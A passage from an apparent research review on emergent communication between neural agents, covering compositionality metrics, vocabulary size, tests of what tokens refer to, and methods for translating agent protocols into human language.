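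Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, introduced two more specific scores. Positional disentanglement measures whether each position in a message is about a single attribute:

$$\text{posdis} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \frac{I(s_j; a_1^j) - I(s_j; a_2^j)}{H(s_j)}.$$

Here $L$ is the length of the message, $s_j$ is the token in position $j$, and $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity gives about another. The attributes $a_1^j$ and $a_2^j$ are the two that the token gives the most information about. The position-by-position code for the rooms again scores 1. The second code scores 0.5, because its last digit gives information only about the right door, while its first digit alone gives none about either door. The other score, bag-of-symbols disentanglement, ignores the order of the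 tokens and measures whether each token's count gives information about only one attribute. Chaabouni and colleagues built one miniature language that scores 1 for position and 0.42 for the bag of symbols, and another that scores 0.43 for position and 1 for the bag of symbols. Researchers who use different scores can therefore disagree about which language is more compositional.

### Generalization without compositionality

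Kottur and colleagues' results suggest that agents need a compositional code to describe objects they haven't seen. Chaabouni and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale, using objects with two to four attributes and 4 to 100 values per attribute. The sender described each object in three to eight tokens (fewer in some runs) from a vocabulary of 5 to 100, and the receiver had to name the value of every attribute. The agents trained on 90% of the objects.

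Many pairs of agents generalized well without a compositional code. Among successful runs, compositionality correlated significantly with accuracy on unseen objects in only 4 of 141 settings. In one setting, with two attributes of 100 values and three-token messages, languages that scored above 98% on unseen objects ranged from 0.02 to 0.72 in positional disentanglement and from 0.11 to 0.64 in topographic similarity. But the more compositional languages usually did generalize well. Of all the languages with positional disentanglement above 0.5, 90% led to more than 80% accuracy on unseen objects.

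Variety in training mattered far more. Accuracy on unseen objects rose steeply with the number of possible objects. Chaabouni and colleagues therefore suggest repeating experiments like Kottur and colleagues' with more than a few dozen objects before concluding that agents can't generalize. They also contradict the earlier paper on vocabulary, finding that once there were enough objects, giving the agents far more possible messages than they needed didn't harm generalization.

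Agents did not learn to communicate when they had too few possible messages. With 10,000 objects, two tokens from a vocabulary of 100 make exactly enough messages for a perfect compositional code. No pair of agents learned to communicate with two tokens, though some did with three. Across the settings with at least 625 objects, the smallest channel that worked had on average 5.9 times as many possible messages as objects. A designer who cuts the channel to the size of the ideal code may therefore end up with agents that can't use it.

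Languages that used larger channels scored lower on topographic similarity and bag-of-symbols disentanglement, as the argument for small vocabularies predicts. Chaabouni and colleagues treat this as a possible fault in the scores, since a good measure of structure shouldn't depend much on channel size. It is hard to tell from these results whether the languages became less regular or the scores became less suitable.

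Two of their languages show how structure might matter to an observer. Agents using either language scored above 99% on unseen objects, but one language was much more structured, with a positional disentanglement of 0.70 against 0.05. The researchers kept one token of each message in place and shuffled the others among the messages. In the more structured language, the receiver could name the first attribute 89% of the time from the third token alone, and the second attribute 68% of the time from the second token alone. The first token mostly resolved ambiguities in the other two. In the less structured language, the receiver could name neither attribute more than 8% of the time from any single token. Chaabouni and colleagues cite their own difficulty in analysing less structured languages as a sign that compositional codes are easier for people to read.

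New agents also learned more compositional languages faster. The researchers paired a fixed, trained sender with an untrained receiver and measured the correlation between positional disentanglement, a measure of compositionality, and learning speed. The correlation was 0.87 for receivers like the original, 0.71 for smaller ones and 0.35 for those with a different architecture. A human observer differs from the original receiver far more than any of these networks do.

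Carmeli and colleagues later left topographic similarity out of their work on quantized messages because it didn't track accuracy well, especially when the receiver had many distractors to choose from. *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) points out that most experiments give agents enough characters to assign a separate one to every attribute value, which human languages don't do. It also compares emergent and natural languages on the same score and finds the emergent ones much less compositional.

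### Vocabulary size in groups of agents

In larger groups, an observer can use a single dictionary only if the agents agree on what the tokens mean. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, varied the vocabulary size from 2 to 500 tokens in groups of agents that identified photographs with one-token messages. They measured agreement as the probability that two agents use the same token for the same scene.

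When half the agents only spoke and the other half only listened, increasing the vocabulary from 10 tokens to 100 reduced agreement among the speakers from 80.5% to 18.5%, and 500 tokens reduced it to 6.1%. The agents could still play well because each listener learned the habits of every speaker, but an observer would have to compile a separate dictionary for each speaker. Ten tokens kept the speakers in agreement but were too few for the task. Toquebiau and colleagues note that nobody can determine the best vocabulary size in advance, since it depends on the pictures and the number of distractors.

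Vocabulary size mattered much less when every agent both spoke and listened, and learned to imitate the speakers it heard. With more than 35 tokens available, agreement stayed above 81% and success above 96%. The agents used only 31 to 35 tokens for 95% of their messages, even with hundreds available. Changing the agents' roles produced a small shared vocabulary without the designer imposing one. The tokens still had no simple translations. In a set of celebrity photographs, token 71 was associated with smiling, youth and blond hair, among other attributes, and token 93 with men who had grey hair and weren't young.

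Two agents can develop different languages even when they share a vocabulary of only four tokens. In *From Grunts to Grammar* by Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025), two agents had to pick up the more valuable of two items together, though each could see the value of only one. They sent each other one of four tokens at every step. Two agents that had trained only with each other succeeded in 98.7% of games, but an agent paired with a copy of itself succeeded in only 6.5%, because each had learned to understand its partner's language but not its own. With three agents in the group, success with a copy rose to 94.4%. Topographic similarity also changed with the size of the group, although the vocabulary stayed the same. It was highest for two agents that had also practised with copies of themselves, but Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues warn that such a small group may have fitted its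 language to one partner.

### What discreteness costs

Designers are unlikely to use a more readable channel if the agents do much worse with it. Li and colleagues compared continuous vectors, bit strings and one-hot tokens in three tasks. In the simplest, each of five agents knows only its own identity number and chooses one of five levers, and the group scores more when they choose different ones. Choosing at random earns 67% of the maximum on average. Continuous vectors did best in this task, 32-bit strings were the best of the discrete messages, and one-hot tokens weren't far behind. In a hunting game, 32-bit strings matched continuous vectors, and every discrete channel did far better than no communication.

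The pattern changed when three simulated robots had to carry a package together. One-hot tokens did about as well as continuous vectors, with 32 tokens working best, while longer bit strings made performance worse. Performance in the lever game dropped with more than 128 one-hot tokens, and with 256 the walking robots did worse than robots that didn't communicate. A modest vocabulary can therefore help agents learn, apart from any effect on readability.

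The tokens weren't the only link between these agents, though. Each agent weights the messages it receives by their relevance to it, and its network receives the weights along with the messages. The weights are real numbers that depend on the other agents' observations as well as the agent's own. An observer who records only the tokens would miss any information in the weights. When Li and colleagues made all the weights equal in the hunting game, performance fell much more with discrete messages than with continuous ones.

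Carmeli and colleagues found that much of the performance lost with discrete messages was due to the training method. They compared continuous vectors, Gumbel-softmax and their quantized messages, which round each number to one of a few levels. The agents had to identify synthetic objects, photographs or customers' questions to a bank, or to classify those questions. Gumbel-softmax did much worse than continuous vectors, especially when there were many candidates. Quantized messages did as well as continuous ones in every game, and the receiver could pick out the right synthetic object from 10,000. With about 50 numbers per message, two levels gave almost perfect performance.

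It would be hard to make a useful dictionary from those messages. The best quantized channels had 10 levels and usually 100 numbers per message, which allows $10^{100}$ messages. For 1,000 test objects, the sender produced 1,000 different messages, whereas a Gumbel-softmax sender limited to one token produced 58. When the receiver only had to sort the bank's customer questions into 77 classes, a quantized sender still gave each of 1,042 questions its own message. Seventy-seven messages would have been enough, so these agents were far from the minimum that Kharitonov and colleagues observed. This may be because Carmeli and colleagues' main experiments rounded the messages only after training, so the agents had learned on a continuous channel.

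Message length can matter as much as vocabulary size. In *CtD*, Carmeli and colleagues let agents describe phrases of several concepts and varied how many tokens each message could contain. With tokens from a learned codebook, accuracy and compositionality rose together until the message was as long as the phrase. With Gumbel-softmax and quantized messages produced one word at a time, accuracy mostly continued to rise with length, while compositionality scores stayed the same or fell. A designer who chose the length by accuracy alone in those systems would therefore get longer messages that are no more compositional.

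According to the recent paper *Learning what to say and how precisely*, agents that treat messages as discrete actions still learn inefficiently and often end up with worse strategies. But *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) found similar success rates, between 70% and 74%, for agents with discrete tokens and agents with continuous vectors. Discrete tokens also made oversight easier, without requiring anyone to understand the messages. The researchers trained decision trees to copy the agents' behaviour, then used software to check the trees against formal requirements. Because the software can handle only a finite number of states, they first had to sort the continuous vectors into 128 clusters. The trees copied the agents with discrete tokens 11.6 to 13.2 percentage points more faithfully, and the checks ran three to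 four times faster. The paper claims this advantage only for finite-state checking, since other verification methods might narrow the gap.

### Structure and human readers

An experiment that changes only one feature of the channel can show that the feature affects the messages, for instance that a larger vocabulary makes speakers disagree. Concluding that people will understand the messages better also requires evidence that the measured property helps people. Many of the results also apply only to agents that solved their task, because Kharitonov and colleagues and Chaabouni and colleagues excluded failed runs.

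*Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2022) reviews experiments in which adults learned compositional artificial languages faster and better than less compositional ones. The adults also used the structure to describe new things in ways that others understood. These results make it reasonable to expect that an observer would learn a compositional emergent protocol faster than an arbitrary one, provided that its parts correspond to distinctions the observer can recognise.

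The same review gives a reason why agents' protocols so often lack structure. People can't memorize a separate expression for everything they might say, or a different language for every partner, so they need regular patterns. Neural networks usually have enough capacity to memorize both. Galke and colleagues propose limiting that capacity and having agents alternate between speaking and listening. The memoryless answerer and the two-way groups of Toquebiau and colleagues fit this proposal, and in both cases the change to the agents seems to have mattered at least as much as the number of tokens.

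Some researchers report scores and also give tokens human labels. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026) reports that tokens 1 to 4 mainly encode "target discovery", 5 to 8 "obstacle avoidance", 9 to 12 "coordination requests" and 13 to 16 "status updates". These labels come from a clustering analysis that found correlations between tokens and concepts. As in the two-token picture game, a token may instead refer to something that usually occurs at the same time, such as being near a wall when there is an obstacle to avoid.

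## Tests of what the tokens refer to

Since 2018, researchers have tested proposed labels for tokens by removing the thing a token supposedly refers to, or by replacing the message and watching what the receiver does. These tests are more direct than looking for correlations. Most have used small networks that exchange tokens about photographs.

### Tokens read as categories

The two-picture game of Lazaridou and colleagues was also an early test of whether tokens stand for kinds of object. The 463 concepts in the game fall into 20 broader categories, such as weapons and mammals. The researchers grouped the concepts by the token that the sender used most often for each one. They then measured purity, the share of concepts that belong to the most common category in their group. A group of eight weapons and two mammals, for example, is 80% pure.

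In the best run, where the sender used 58 of 100 tokens, purity was 46%, 27 percentage points higher than if tokens had been assigned at random. With a vocabulary of 10, it was 35%, 18 points above chance. Senders that used only two tokens reached about 20%. Purity could hardly have been high in those runs, because two groups can have at most two majority categories. The interpretation of the two tokens as "living" and "non-living" came from looking at the groups.

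Both agents saw the same two photographs, so they could have relied on details of those particular pictures. Lazaridou and colleagues ran a second version in which the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. Purity rose in all four settings that they tested in both versions, in one case from 41% to 45%. But the purity expected by chance also rose, and the margin over chance grew in only one setting. The researchers called their evidence from the first version tentative, but concluded that the tokens seemed to capture general properties of objects.

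### Agents that succeed on noise

*How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) rebuilt both versions and examined how the agents represented the pictures. In this game, a vision network already trained to recognise objects turns each photograph into 4,096 numbers. Each agent converts those numbers into its own vector, which it uses to choose or interpret tokens. If tokens stand for kinds of object, two pictures of avocados should have similar vectors in both agents.

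Vectors from different networks can have different lengths, and the same position can mean different things, so comparing them number by number makes no sense. Representational similarity analysis compares relations between pictures instead. For every pair of pictures, the researcher computes the cosine similarity of their vectors $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

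which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Each network yields one list of similarities, and the score is the Spearman rank correlation between two such lists. Topographic similarity works in the same way, except that it compares objects with messages.

Two agents can agree perfectly with each other while both treat the most similar pair of pictures as the least similar. For example, two pictures of avocados might have a similarity of 0.8 in the input, while a picture of a telephone has a similarity of 0.2 to the first avocado and 0.1 to the second. If the same three pairs have similarities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 in the sender and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 in the receiver, the pairs fall in the same order in both agents, so the agents score 1 with each other. That order is the reverse of the one in the input, so each agent scores −1 with the input.

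Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents moved somewhat in that direction. In the 96 of 100 runs that learned the same-picture game, the sender and receiver had a similarity score of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the input. In the four failed runs, they scored only 0.39 with each other but higher with the input, at 0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver. Only 19 runs learned the different-picture game. In those, the agents scored 0.90 with each other, and the sender scored 0.40 and the receiver 0.37 with the input.

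Pictures of the same concept were less alike in the sender than in the input. Two such pictures were on average 1.94 standard deviations more similar than a typical pair in the input, but only 0.57 in the sender. The similarity of two avocado pictures fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while that of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. If the tokens named kinds of object and the agents had only stopped representing differences they never needed, such as those between one dog and another, their score with the input would also have fallen, but pictures of the same concept would have become more alike. The different-picture game reduced this problem but did not remove it.

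Bouchacourt and Baroni then gave the trained agents vectors of random numbers, which depict nothing. The table shows how often the best pair of agents from each version succeeded. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

| Trained on | Same pictures | Different pictures of the same concepts | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

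A token that meant "mammal" would not help the agents choose between two noise vectors. They nearly always chose correctly, so their tokens must be able to carry some other feature that noise also has. If that feature tends to differ between photographs of mammals and photographs of weapons, the tokens will correlate with those categories in a log of the photographs, even if the agents never use the categories. The noise test therefore undermines a label inferred from correlation alone.

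Both pairs of agents did better on noise than on different photographs of the same concepts. A code that names kinds of object should produce the opposite result, so the agents probably don't use categories for photographs and something else for noise. Bouchacourt and Baroni also drew 1,000 pairs of noise vectors and swapped which of the two was the target. The sender's most probable token changed in more than 99% of cases, which suggests that a token describes a contrast between the two inputs, such as which has more of some feature. A dictionary that pairs each token with a kind of picture would misdescribe such a code.

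These results come from agents with 100 tokens, but the patterns were the same for vocabularies of 2 to 1,000 tokens. Shrinking the vocabulary did not bring the tokens closer to human categories.

In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) found the same drift away from the pictures with a more recent vision network. They also found that topographic similarity rises with the agents' agreement with each other, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the messages describe anything people would notice in the pictures. They point out that many later studies of referential games never checked for drift, including those by Ren and colleagues and by Chaabouni and colleagues. Some of those studies used lists of attributes instead of pictures, but agents convert these lists into their own vectors too, so the same drift could happen.

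Kouwenhoven and colleagues prevented the drift by adding a penalty to the training objective whenever the similarities between the agents' vectors departed from those between the inputs. Success in the game stayed the same and topographic similarity rose. The penalty did not help with harder pairs of pictures, such as a tree that has smashed into a car and a car that has smashed into a tree. Keeping the agents' vectors close to the pictures was therefore not enough to make their messages express who did what to whom.

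### Changing the pictures or the game

If agents rely on low-level details because both see the same ones, a designer can make those details differ between them. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, trained two agents on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, without a pretrained vision network. Each agent saw its own copy of the target, randomly cropped, with shifted colours and blur. The sender chose one of 2,048 tokens, and the receiver had to find the target among 128 pictures, where guessing succeeds 0.8% of the time.

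Agents trained without the alterations found the right photograph 91.2% of the time and the right patch of noise 43.4% of the time. When they also shared a vision network, they found the right patch of noise 84.7% of the time. Agents trained with the alterations passed the noise test, as their success on noise fell to 0.8%, exactly the level of guessing. Their success on photographs also fell by about ten points, to 81.5%.

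Agents can also pass that test for uninteresting reasons. When Dessì and colleagues trained the older sender design of Lazaridou and colleagues on the 128-picture game without alterations, it passed, but the agents found the right photograph only 31.2% of the time. Dessì and colleagues themselves say that passing isn't sufficient evidence that tokens have human meanings. They therefore compared the tokens with the photographs' category labels in two ways. Normalized mutual information is the information that tokens and labels share, divided by the average of their entropies. The second score is the average closeness, in the lexical database WordNet, of the categories that share a token. Both run from 0 to 1. They repeated the comparison with several vocabularies:

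| Vocabulary | Tokens used | Success on photographs | Normalized mutual information | WordNet closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 512 | 68.8% | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| 1,024 | 1,023 | 76.3% | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 2,048 | 2,042 | 81.5% | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| 4,096 | 2,461 | 77.7% | 0.58 | 0.17 |

The tokens matched human categories less well on both scores when the vocabulary was small, but the first score rises with the number of tokens even when they mean nothing. With 50,000 pictures in 1,000 categories, equally frequent tokens assigned at random would score about 0.36 for a vocabulary of 512 and 0.51 for 2,048. The actual tokens beat these chance scores by about 0.12 with the smaller vocabulary and 0.07 with the larger one. WordNet closeness doesn't have this bias, and it was still better with the larger vocabulary, probably because a token that covers fewer pictures can cover a narrower range of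 things. The evidence on vocabulary size is therefore mixed, and it gives no clear reason to expect fewer tokens to match human categories better.

Dessì and colleagues looked at pictures that shared a token and could easily describe some of the groups, such as birds on branches or dogs indoors, which are sensible categories even though English has no single word for them. The pictures in other groups resembled each other only loosely, such as objects that glow in the dark or artefacts with simple flat shapes. The agents also succeeded 72.0% of the time when they used the tokens for 80 categories they had never seen. An observer could write a dictionary of such phrases, but Dessì and colleagues left open whether it would be good enough for people working with the agents.

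A sender can also win by giving each picture a code that, like a fingerprint, identifies it without describing it. Mihai and Hare (2021), in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, tested for this by counting how many of the five pictures that the receiver ranked highest out of 128 showed the same kind of object as the target. A code that fully captured the kind of object would give 5. Pure fingerprinting would average 1.4, rather than the figure near 1 that they give, because about a tenth of the other pictures belong to the target's class and would sometimes reach the top five even if the receiver ranked the target first and the rest at random.

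Agents that learned everything from scratch averaged 1.5, barely above that floor, although they found the target 94% of the time. Adding noise to the sender's pictures made no difference. Altering the pictures separately for each agent raised the count to 2.00 but cut success to 72%. Having the sender also work out how far its picture had been rotated, which should require recognising the object, gave 2.05. Combining the separate alterations with the rotation task gave 2.22, still far from 5, and success fell to 53%. A message that conveyed only the class would lead to the right picture just 7% of the time, so even these messages contained a good deal of other information. Mihai and Hare say this extra information could be meaningful, such as the colour of a car, or simply a more robust fingerprint, and they call their measure crude.

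Synthetic pictures give a designer much more control. In *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) used 64 kinds of object defined by colour, size and shape. The two agents saw the target against different walls and floors, so those details couldn't help them. The agents learned to represent an attribute more accurately when the protocol sorted objects by it. But the researchers had first trained the agents' vision networks to recognise the 64 kinds, and the game rewarded the same attributes that defined the objects. A designer can't arrange this for everything that might appear in an ordinary photograph.

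### Messages that nobody acts on

The tests so far concern what the sender puts into a message, but in the Guess Number game the receiver sometimes ignored perfectly informative messages. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, from positive listening, where at least one message changes an agent's behaviour.

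One experiment shows that signalling can easily mislead an observer. In each round, two agents with partly conflicting interests see a new table of rewards, send each other one token, and then act at the same time. There are 2, 4 or 8 actions and 4, 6 or 10 tokens. After training, an agent's token gave information about its next action. In a plot of one pair, an agent used different tokens for its two actions, as if it were announcing its move.

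Lowe and colleagues then kept the round fixed, gave the receiving agent each possible token in turn, and recorded how its action probabilities changed. For one round, the influence of the message is

$$\sum_{m}\sum_{a} p(m)\,p(a \mid m)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid m)}{p(a)},$$

where $p(m)$ is the probability that the sender emits token $m$, and $p(a \mid m)$ is the probability that the receiver takes action $a$ when the experimenter inserts $m$. If the receiver behaves in the same way whatever arrives, the influence is zero. Lowe and colleagues found next to no influence in 89.3% of rounds with two actions, 97.9% with four and 99.9% with eight.

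When the researchers replaced every message with a random token throughout training, so that no message could ever be useful, the correlation between an agent's tokens and its own actions was just as strong. The signals were therefore not left over from an earlier attempt to communicate. The correlation nearly disappeared when each agent used separate networks for acting and for sending. In the original design, one network did both, so the features that determined the action also shaped the token. The receiver had little use for the tokens, because it could predict the other agent's action about as well from the table of rewards.

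An agent can also respond to messages without the logs showing any correlation between the messages and its actions. Suppose one agent always announces its move truthfully and the other uses each announcement to choose the best reply, which depends on the table of rewards. Averaged over many tables, each announcement is paired with each reply equally often, so the correlation is zero.

Li and colleagues measured how much agents in their hunting game listened to each other by training a classifier to predict an agent's actions from the messages it had received. Predictions were generally better with larger vocabularies. Listening would produce this result, but so could sender and receiver reacting to the same prey. To tell these explanations apart, an observer has to change the message while leaving the prey where it is.

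The test result also depends on how the observer changes the message. If the observer switches the channel off, for instance by sending only zeros, the receiver gets an input it never saw in training and may fail for that reason, even if the messages carried nothing useful. Lowe and colleagues recommend substituting messages that the agents could have sent. To measure how much the channel helps, they recommend training a second set of agents without one. A small vocabulary makes substitution easier because the observer can try every token in every test round.

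### Perfect coordination with opposite readings

Agents that listen and act correctly may still attach different meanings to a token. In the experiments in *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), the sender sees whether a light is red or green, and the receiver, in another room, opens or closes a switch. Each colour has one correct action, but the agents aren't told which. They share only the token and a reward of 1 or −1, and they take turns as sender and receiver.

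Suppose red calls for opening the switch and green for closing it. The first agent sends A for red and B for green, and the second agent opens on A and closes on B. When they change roles, the second agent sends B for red and A for green, and the first agent opens on B and closes on A. They win every round, but if the first agent received A, its own message for red, it would close the switch. The researchers call this a successful misunderstanding.

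After 10,000 rounds, pairs of agents earned the maximum reward in effectively all of 1,000 repetitions. But on average, the receiver responded to a token as the sender would have only 49% of the time. Their responses nearly always matched in about 40% of repetitions and almost never matched in another 40%. This difference didn't show in the reward until a third agent joined. Groups that had begun with a shared interpretation of the tokens recovered, but the others generally didn't, and the average reward was still only 0.80 after 10,000 more rounds.

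Groups that started with three agents, all of which played with one another, almost always developed a shared reading. The receiver's action matched the sender's own reading 98% of the time, and a fourth agent could join without lasting harm. The reading is shared because each agent has to understand the other two with a single set of responses, which requires those two to send the same code. All three therefore send one code, and each must respond correctly to the code it sends itself.

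The argument fails if two of the three agents never meet. When the experiment kept two agents apart, reward during training was again close to the maximum, but the match between readings dropped to 50%. Average reward fell when these two agents began to play together, ending at 0.71. Four agents in two groups, playing only across the groups, had the same problem. The conditions for a shared reading are therefore at least three agents and contact between every pair. The researchers confirmed this with unequal rewards and with three states and actions. They suggest using a team of three to detect whether another agent shares the team's reading, since an agent that coordinates with one member in every situation presumably does.

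These agents learned from simple tables of past rewards in tiny worlds, and a reading that all the agents share may not be one that a person would guess. But the result shows how a dictionary of even two tokens can mislead. An observer who sees the first agent send A for red, and assumes that it will open the switch when it receives A, will be wrong every time.

### Predicting the situation from four tokens

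A probe is a classifier that an observer trains to predict a fact from the messages. Zhang (2026), in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, applied one to the messages of two small networks that had to meet at a treasure on a grid of 25 squares. At every step, each agent sent one of four tokens. The agents either developed their own protocol or used a fixed rule that chose the token according to the direction of the treasure. The probe correctly predicted the agent's situation 58% of the time when the agents had developed their own protocol and 100% of the time when they used the fixed rule. Guessing would have been correct 25% of the time.

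The emergent tokens therefore carried some of the information that the experimenter tested for, but it wasn't easy to recover even with a vocabulary of four. The 100% was expected because the rule was built from directions of this kind. A token that reliably conveyed something else, such as the sender's next move, could still have scored badly. Zhang didn't alter any messages, so the probe doesn't show whether the receiver used the information that the classifier found.

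The study is also small, with 500 training episodes in each of 10 runs. It reports an entropy of 2.6 bits for the emergent tokens, which can't be right because the maximum for four tokens is 2 bits. The 58% is best taken as one more sign that a tiny vocabulary can remain partly opaque, not as an estimate of how opaque such protocols usually are.

### How to test a proposed label

Suppose that an observer thinks token 7 means "dog". The experiments above suggest the following procedure.

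1. Write down in advance what the label predicts: which pictures should make the sender emit token 7, and what the receiver should do on getting it.
2. Check on new pictures that token 7 goes with dogs more often than it would if the tokens were shuffled. If it doesn't, drop the label.
3. Separate dogs from whatever usually comes with them. Use dogs in unusual places, cats in the usual ones, and pictures matched for brightness. Keep the dog and change the distractor, to see whether the token describes the dog or a comparison. Include noise, on which a code for kinds of object should fail.
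4. Insert token 7 when the sender has chosen something else, and leave the pictures as they are. The receiver should now pick the dog. Then replace token 7 with other tokens from the vocabulary, and its preference for the dog should weaken.
5. Repeat the tests for each agent, in both roles and with each partner, and again after any further training. If the results differ, the dictionary needs a separate entry for each case.

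## Attempts to decode finished protocols

The procedure above tests a label that an observer already has in mind. Decoding methods supply labels by turning a trained protocol into a dictionary, a set of rules or an English translation. Researchers have proposed such methods since 2017 and have mostly tried them on small networks playing games.

### Translating by belief

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, proposed that two messages mean the same thing if they give a listener the same beliefs about the sender's situation. Ordinary machine translation learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, and nobody has such pairs for agents and people. Even messages that an agent and a person send in the same situation may serve different purposes.

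Suppose that the sender's situation is $x_a$, the listener sees $x_b$, and the message is $z$. The resulting belief gives a probability to each situation the sender might be in:

$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b) = \frac{p(z \mid x_a)\,p(x_a, x_b)}{\sum_{x'_a} p(z \mid x'_a)\,p(x'_a, x_b)}.$$

In other words, the listener weighs each situation by how common it is and by how likely a sender in that situation would be to send $z$. The score for translating $z$ as $z'$ is

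$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(\beta(z, X_b)\,\|\,\beta(z', X_b)\big) \mid z, z'\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero if the two beliefs are identical and grows as they differ more. The score averages this divergence over situations, giving most weight to those in which both messages are likely. The best translation is the phrase with the lowest score. The method estimates the average from a random sample because there are usually too many situations to include them all.

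One could instead define meaning by behaviour, so that two messages mean the same if they make the listener do the same thing. Andreas and colleagues show how the two definitions differ with an example about three shapes. One language has a name for each shape, and the other has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener must pull one lever if the shape is large and another if it is small. The hexagon and the only shape with few sides are large, and the other many-sided shape is small.

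A listener who hears "many" gives the hexagon a probability of one half, so translating "hexagon" as "many" has a divergence of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. A listener who hears "few" gives the hexagon a probability of zero, which makes the divergence infinite. Translation by belief therefore gives "many", while translation by behaviour gives "few", because only that word ensures the listener pulls the right lever, though it leaves them with a false belief about the shape. Andreas and colleagues preferred translation by belief because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as work with them.

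Translating by belief can reduce the listener's reward, but only by a limited amount. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the score is at most $D$, a listener who acts rationally on the translation earns on average at most $\sqrt{2D}$ less than one who understands the original. The proof uses $\delta$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the original and translated beliefs give to any event. Switching between these beliefs changes the expected reward of any action by at most $\delta$. The translation can therefore make the best action look at most $\delta$ worse than it is, and the action the listener chooses look at most $\delta$ better, so the listener loses at most $2\delta$. By Pinsker's inequality, the average $\delta$ is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, so the average loss is at most $\sqrt{2D}$.

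A score of 0.005 guarantees a loss of at most 0.1. At 0.5, the limit is 1, the whole range of the reward, so the guarantee is useful only for close translations.

Andreas and colleagues tested the method on three games. In the first, the sender had to indicate one of two colours, and in the second, one of two photographs of birds. In the third, two cars that couldn't see each other had to cross a small map without colliding. The human phrases came from existing descriptions of colours and birds, and from about 400 driving games between paid volunteers, who could send one to three words at a time. To score the translations, the researchers built a statistical model of a human listener that used a phrase to choose which of two situations the sender was in. Its choices matched those of real people 83% of the time on colours and 77% on birds and driving.

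For colours and birds, translation by belief beat both random translation and a more conventional method, which picks the phrase people use most often in the situations where the agent sends the message. The model listener did slightly better with translated colour messages than with human ones. This suggests that the agents had found a better strategy than people and that the translation preserved it.

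Translation was much harder in the driving task. The model listener identified the right situation 77% of the time from human messages but only 57% from translated agent messages, where guessing gives 50%. In the other direction, the agent identified the right situation 61% of the time from translated human messages, compared with 85% from another agent's. When the researchers replayed human drivers' moves and translated their messages for an agent, the average reward was 1.54 with translation by belief, 1.49 with the conventional method and 1.35 with random translation, compared with 1.93 for two agents driving together.

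The agents in all three games exchanged continuous vectors of 64 numbers, so translation doesn't require discrete messages. The method can translate a vector that has never occurred before because it estimates how likely the sender is to produce each vector in each situation, rather than counting repetitions. Andreas and colleagues obtained this estimate by training a second network to imitate the sender's messages. They also added random noise to the channel, which smooths the estimate. The human side of the dictionary was a finite list, such as the 50 most frequent two-word phrases in the descriptions of birds. The method always returns the best phrase on the list, even if it is a poor translation, so an observer also needs to check its score.

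If people play a game in several ways and one of them matches the agent's exactly, the method can find the match even if few people play that way. For instance, some drivers might report their position on the map and others their position relative to a landmark. The conventional method would favour the more common way of reporting, whichever the agent used.

### Reading nine messages and sending them back

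A protocol with very few messages needs no translation model. Mul, Bouchacourt and Bruni (2019), in *Mastering emergent language*, trained an agent called the Guide to carry out instructions in a grid world, such as putting a green box next to a green ball. They placed a channel between the part of its network that processes the scene and the part that chooses an action. The channel carried two tokens from a vocabulary of three, so the Guide could send only nine messages. They then gave these messages to a new agent, the Learner, which learned the tasks faster with them.

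To decode the messages, Mul and colleagues counted which actions followed each one. They then took over the channel and sent their own messages. When they repeated one message four times, the Learner turned on the spot, as they had predicted from the counts. They also sent 500 random messages that strongly correlated with particular actions, and the Learner took the expected action 76% of the time in one task and 72% in another. Some of these matches may be coincidence, since the Learner could also see the room and act on what it saw.

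The protocol was easy to read partly because the Guide chose its own action from the two tokens, so the messages had to stay close to actions. The table did not stay accurate for long, because the link between messages and actions changed when the Guide began working with the Learner and weakened as training went on. In most tasks, the Learner also came to depend less on the messages. Mul and colleagues sent their own messages at the stage when the Learner responded most to messages.

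In longer tasks, many messages may carry nothing worth decoding. *Bidirectional Emergent Language in Situated Environments* (Wolff, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) found that agents sent meaningful messages only when they couldn't succeed without coordination. In one of the games studied, two agents keep two balls from hitting a wall, and in many positions either agent can catch both. The researchers therefore first replaced incoming messages to find the moments when a different message would have changed an agent's behaviour. A dictionary compiled from every message would mix these informative moments with the rest. They then trained a probe on those moments, for instance to predict an agent's position, though a probe can only confirm or reject a guess that somebody has already made.

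### Translation without paired examples

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, treated a protocol as a foreign language with no dictionary. Their agents sent six tokens from a vocabulary of 64 to identify one photograph among ten. The researchers gave a translation system these messages and English captions of the same kind of photographs, without indicating which caption belonged with which message.

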